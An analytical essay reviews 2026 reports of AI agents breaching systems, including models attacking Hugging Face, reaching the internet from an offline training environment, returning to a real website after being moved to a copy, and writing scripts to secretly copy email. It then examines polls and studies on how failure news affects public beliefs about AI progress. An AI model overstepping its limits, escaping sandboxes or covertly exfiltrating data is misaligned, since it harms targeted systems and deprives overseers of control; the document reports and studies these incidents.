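The companies were unlikely to have been seeking publicity when they disclosed these breaches, though the suspicion is fair, because a company that warns about the power of its own models is also advertising them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* refers to months of "Silicon Valley theatre", in which AI companies call for a slower pace and never seem to follow through. But Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and took another four weeks to tell the Australians, in an email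 to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have come to light.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence too, because the company gave something up to make them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. One reason it gave was the Hugging Face incident, a failure of control. The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber ability. New monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

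A second pause followed in late September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training after its own incidents, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

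Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) relays a report that internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and task authorisation in a model due out in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the day before.

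"Never follow through" is therefore too strong, although both pauses were short and the gap between the shelved model and its successor was only about seven weeks. The delays suggest that OpenAI took its control problem seriously enough to lose time over it. They don't show how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was, and no outsider can test it.

The suspicion of self-interest counts more against forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. None of the four cases comes close to that, and the July attack can't show how fast the danger is growing. Politicians can exaggerate the danger too. When outages hit Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes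 UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations had pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.

### Difficult, authorised, and caused by whom?

Three questions sort most reports of this kind, once it is clear that an AI system did anything at all.

**Was the act difficult?** Only a difficult act should raise anyone's estimate of capability. The word "hacked" doesn't show difficulty, because it covers both the Hugging Face attack and guessing a weak password. A reader should check how well defended the target was, how many agents took part and how many attempts they had.

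Lemkin's agent broke an explicit order, whereas AISI's agents had not been told in their challenge to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought that models with safety training would need telling. Breaking a clear rule is stronger evidence of poor control than overstepping an unstated one, but control over a tool isn't very good either if every limit has to be written down.

People and the model often both cause a breach, so it is better to ask separately whether it would have happened if people had set everything up as they intended, and whether it would have happened with a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target.

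AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account, describes an October test in which the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark involved. The researchers had practically ordered this persistence. But when they moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the substitution and went back to the real one, which nobody had asked them to do. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm that.

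The questions also help identify cases that matter even though no harm was done. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Scripts like these are easy to write, so they should hardly change anyone's view of what AI can do. But nobody had authorised them, and OpenAI thinks training meant to make its models harder to hijack may be the cause, though it isn't sure.

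## What reports of failure do to beliefs about the pace of AI

People who think AI is advancing quickly often blame failure stories when the public doesn't seem to notice. Lovely's complaint about AI's "public face" is a mild version of this. The claim is plausible, but it combines several others:

1. The media report AI's failures out of proportion to its successes.
2. People see those reports.
3. The reports lower people's trust in AI.
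4. People who trust AI less think it is improving more slowly.

Trust here means willingness to rely on an AI system or the company behind it. Perceived risk is how much harm someone expects, and perceived pace is how fast they think AI is improving. Someone can distrust a chatbot, fear it and still believe it is improving rapidly. Most research measures trust or perceived risk, so it bears on the third link, and the fourth is almost untested.

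Even if failure stories lower trust in AI and lower trust makes progress seem slower, the combined effect could be small. Suppose a month of failure stories lowered trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost trust lowered perceived pace by 0.1 standard deviations. Through trust, the stories would lower perceived pace by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for anyone to notice. Failure stories might also affect perceived pace directly, if readers take an error like misspelling "December" as a sign that AI hasn't come very far.

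### How much of the coverage is about failure

Whether the press covers AI failures too much depends on the comparison. Newspapers don't report that a chatbot spelled "December" correctly, so they over-report nearly every failure relative to everyday use. They also over-report records, because they don't cover the weeks when no model sets one. A more useful test is whether coverage as a whole leaves readers with a gloomier view of AI than the evidence supports. Nobody seems to have run that test, but two large studies give some idea of the balance of coverage.

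In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,773 English-language items about the use of LLMs in health from December 2022 to December 2024. The items came from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. A word-counting program scored their emotional tone from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The average tone was positive in most channels and neutral in the news, and it generally became more positive over the two years. Few items discussed risks in depth, and those that did mostly warned about inaccurate information.

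This is evidence against the first link, but it is weaker for news than for social media, because news was the most negative of the five channels and supplied only about a tenth of the items. The program also counts emotional words regardless of what they refer to, so an enthusiastic article about a chatbot that helps cancer patients could score as negative because it mentions cancer. Some favourable coverage goes beyond the evidence, though. Zhou and colleagues cite a critique arguing that much of the evidence for claims that AI outperforms doctors was unconvincing or poorly reported.

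*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for harms in 31,252 articles about AI, published by news outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative impact in 12,385 of them, or 40%.

Only a minority of that bad news was about AI getting things wrong. Among the US articles, 37.3% reported social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1% reported malicious use, and 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. (An article could fall into several categories.) These percentages appear to be shares of the articles that reported a negative impact. If so, and if the US pattern is typical, system failures featured in only about 8% of all the AI articles.

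Some stories about hallucinations were probably classed as misinformation, which would make the 8% too low. But the researchers took nine of their 40 search terms from articles about recorded AI incidents, which may have made failures overrepresented in the sample. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls. Even with generous allowances for these problems, failure stories were a minority of AI coverage up to late 2024. Neither study covers 2026, so the balance may have changed since the agent break-ins.

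### Who hears about the failures

In 2025, 47% of US adults said they had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The 2025 share was 62% among people aged 18 to 29 and 32% among those 65 and over. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

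Neither figure shows how many people had seen a story about a failure. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. The scenarios were based on publicly reported incidents and illustrated 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures that a user can see in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as careless collection of training data.

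People could have learned about hallucinations from the news or from using a chatbot. More than 60% of US adults say they interact with AI at least several times a week, according to Stanford HAI. The kind of failure people know best is one that any user can run into, which hints that personal experience matters. So the second link holds in the sense that many people know AI makes mistakes, but nobody can say how much of that knowledge comes from headlines.

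### After watching a machine make mistakes

"Algorithm Aversion" (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports the best-known experiments on the third link. Participants and a statistical model both forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the real results. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's results, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

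Later experiments narrowed this result. In "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice if they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. People don't seem to distrust machines from the start, so the distrust may come from seeing their errors. In "Watch Me Improve" (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. People began to treat the two differently once they were familiar with the advisers and their errors, but showing them that an adviser was learning offset the effect of familiarity.

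That last finding is the most relevant to beliefs about pace. A typical failure story doesn't mention whether the system has improved. If people react less harshly to errors when they can see improvement, a story might damage trust less by including how last year's model did on the same task.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to the news. The participants saw a simple forecasting model's good and bad forecasts together, with their own money at stake. A newspaper reader sees only the failure, which could make the effect larger, but it happens to somebody else, which could make the effect smaller. The experiments also measured whether people relied on the algorithm, not how fast they thought algorithms were improving.

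Surveys of trust don't show a collapse. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat above 2023 and 2024 levels. The question is about companies' conduct, so someone could lose trust because a company used a very capable model to cut jobs. In a 30-country Ipsos survey cited by Stanford HAI, the share of people who think AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. The share who said the products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

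Experiments that could explain these trends are scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published up to early 2025. Nearly 60% were surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news coverage. The review found almost no empirical work on attitudes to AGI.

### What "too fast" means

In polls, most Americans say AI is moving too fast and hardly anyone says it is too slow. These answers at first seem to refute the claim. They come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), two YouGov polls for The Economist (2026), and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

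| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October (Los Angeles Times) | 64% | 27% | 8% |

People who answer "too fast" are comparing the speed of AI with the speed they would like. Someone who thinks AI is barely improving and wants it to stop could choose "too fast", while someone who expects superhuman AI next year and looks forward to it could choose "about right". Politics also affects the answers. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast", while President Trump was arguing against a slowdown. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, the gap between the parties had been only five points.

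People can also believe that AI is progressing rapidly and still have a low opinion of today's systems. In the same YouGov poll, 43% of Americans thought AI was worse than people at thinking and reasoning, 21% thought it was about the same and 17% thought it was better. A story about an absurd mistake might well lower someone's opinion of what AI can do now, but they wouldn't necessarily think AI was improving more slowly, since a weak system can improve quickly.

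TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% of Americans say AI is evolving faster than they expected, but this figure may be an error. YouGov's own article on the poll gives 51% as the share who are pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, and mentions no question about expected speed.

### Forecasts that can be checked

A forecast with a date is a better measure of perceived pace, because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone wants AI to move. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record at forecasting). Two questions were about METR's 80% time horizon.

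| Median answer | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the 80% horizon will reach 8 hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |

The public's date for eight-hour tasks is seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters', which is the clearest evidence that ordinary people expect slower progress. But the three groups almost agreed about the rest of 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and even the public's forecast implied that it would double in a little over eight months. If the horizon kept growing at the rate any of the three groups expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours between September and December 2027.

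The public's answer of 2037 therefore implies a dramatic slowdown after this year, and the experts' answer of 2030 implies a much smaller one. Some members of the public may really expect a dramatic slowdown. Others may have answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers were consistent, and few probably had a clear idea of what an eight-hour task at 80% success involves.

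One of these forecasts, the public's median for the end of the year, was already too low before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR published a higher estimate, 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median was only 18 minutes higher than the public's, and the superforecasters' only 24 minutes higher. By this measure, the public underestimated progress only slightly more than the experts and superforecasters did.

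The difference extends beyond one benchmark. Stanford HAI reports that the public's forecasts of AI capabilities matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and that the public expected slower progress than the experts did in 71% of the rest. The public therefore expected slower progress in about 65% of all cases and faster progress in about 26%.

In one exception, the public gave a higher probability than the experts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis. Whether Alpöge's proof with Claude counts as AI solving it depends on the wording of the question, but the public's forecast looks better than the experts' here. This may have been partly luck, because people who know little about a question often choose a probability near the middle, which is higher than the experts' figure when that figure is very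 low.

Anyone who relies on a highlight at the front of the Stanford HAI chapter will also greatly overestimate the gap between experts and the public. The highlight states that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The body of the chapter gives the experts' median as 18% and the difference between the groups as 8.2 points, so the 80% must be a mistake.

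Most of the experts do not expect AI to overtake people at everything soon, either. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

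The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Those months included the widely read stories about GPT-5 and a supposed stall. The stories may have kept the public's average from rising further, but it would also have hardly moved if most people paid little attention to AI news of any kind. The question is also about impact, which depends on adoption and regulation as well as pace.

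### Other reasons for the gap

Many people use free or older models, so their own experience may not reflect what the best models can do. Differences by age partly fit this explanation. In the YouGov poll from the end of May, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI reasoned at least as well as people, compared with 31% of those 45 and older, and younger adults interact with AI more often. But these surveys didn't record which models people used. Younger adults are also the most likely to have heard a lot about AI. If coverage mainly made AI look incapable, we would expect them to have the lowest opinion of its reasoning, unless their own use of it outweighed what they read.

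Company hype could produce a gap even without failure stories. Someone who hears for two years that the next model will change everything, and then gets a modest upgrade, has good reason to discount the next announcement. GPT-5 disappointed people even though it was almost exactly on trend. Hype is hard to separate from failure news because the two often arrive together, as when a launch goes badly and reporters compare the product with the promises.

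Progress in specialised fields is also hard for most people to see. If that explains the gap between the public and the experts, the gap should be widest on specialised subjects. For 2030, the experts expected accuracy on FrontierMath to be 25 points higher than the public did, compared with a difference of only about 8 points for work hours and for rides in self-driving cars. But the gap on work hours is large in proportion, because the experts' 18% is nearly double the public's 10%. The Millennium Prize forecast is evidence against the explanation.

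The experts, rather than the public, could be wrong. They are more favourable to AI in general, and 73% of them expect it to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. People who choose to work on a technology tend to believe in it. The only horizon estimate so far supports the experts over the public, but it can't show whether 2030 or 2037 is the better date.

### When a failure makes AI look faster

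Reports of agents that break into other companies' systems could have the opposite effect from the "December" video, because they reveal abilities readers may not have known about. News coverage already mixed the two kinds of failure before 2026. Allaham and colleagues grouped "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in one category and found that, within it, left-leaning US outlets focused on a lack of capability and robustness, such as guardrails that were easy to break, while right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous capabilities and possible human extinction. Grouping these stories as "failure coverage" could hide two real effects that cancel out.

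By September 2026 people were worried about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in its survey feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that more feared people would use AI to harm others. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's had a similar number, the three-point change could easily be chance.

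These are measures of perceived risk, and polls on the pace of AI show no matching jump. The share of Americans who called the pace "too fast" was between 63% and 71% before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and 64% in the October poll. The polls are easier to compare without the people who gave no opinion. Among the rest, the share was 75% in February, 71% and 74% in May, and 65% in October, so if anything it fell.

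That fall probably isn't real. Three organisations ran the polls, and some seem to have made it easier than others to answer "not sure". People with no firm view may pick "about right" if they have to choose. The differences between the polls could hide a small rise, but a large one would probably have shown up. The break-ins could still have changed how fast people think AI is moving without changing whether they think it is *too* fast.

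### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured how news of AI failures affects people's estimates of the pace of AI progress. Research on machine error measures how much people rely on the machine, polls measure whether people approve of the pace, and forecasting surveys don't record what respondents have read. An experiment to test the effect would be fairly simple.

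Researchers would recruit several thousand adults and randomly assign each to read one set of real news items. One group would read about AI failing at easy tasks, such as spelling "December". Another would read about agents breaking into computer systems, a third about record results, and a fourth about something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then answer separate questions about trust, risk, AI's present abilities and the pace of AI progress. The questions about pace would ask for numbers, such as the length of the longest software task that the best model will be able to complete 80% of the time six months from now.

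A random half of each group would first learn the current figure. A low forecast from someone who hadn't seen it could mean either that they think AI is improving slowly or that they underestimate what it can do today. If failure stories lowered forecasts only among people who hadn't seen the figure, the stories would mainly be affecting beliefs about AI's present ability.

A study would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, a null result would not rule out an effect as small as the 0.03 in the earlier illustration.

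Even if both trust and estimates of pace fell, the loss of trust might not have caused the lower estimates. To test this, a fifth group could read about a company that took weeks to tell a victim about a breach, with the details of how the breach happened left out. The story should lower trust in the company while revealing little about what its models can do. If this group's trust fell but its estimates of pace didn't, the fourth link would look doubtful.

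The effect of one article may fade within days, but real readers see such stories repeatedly. Some participants could therefore receive a new item every week and answer the questions again after a month. At the end of the six months, the researchers could also compare everyone's forecasts with what had happened. If the people who read about failures had made lower but more accurate forecasts, the stories would have corrected an overestimate rather than made people underrate progress.
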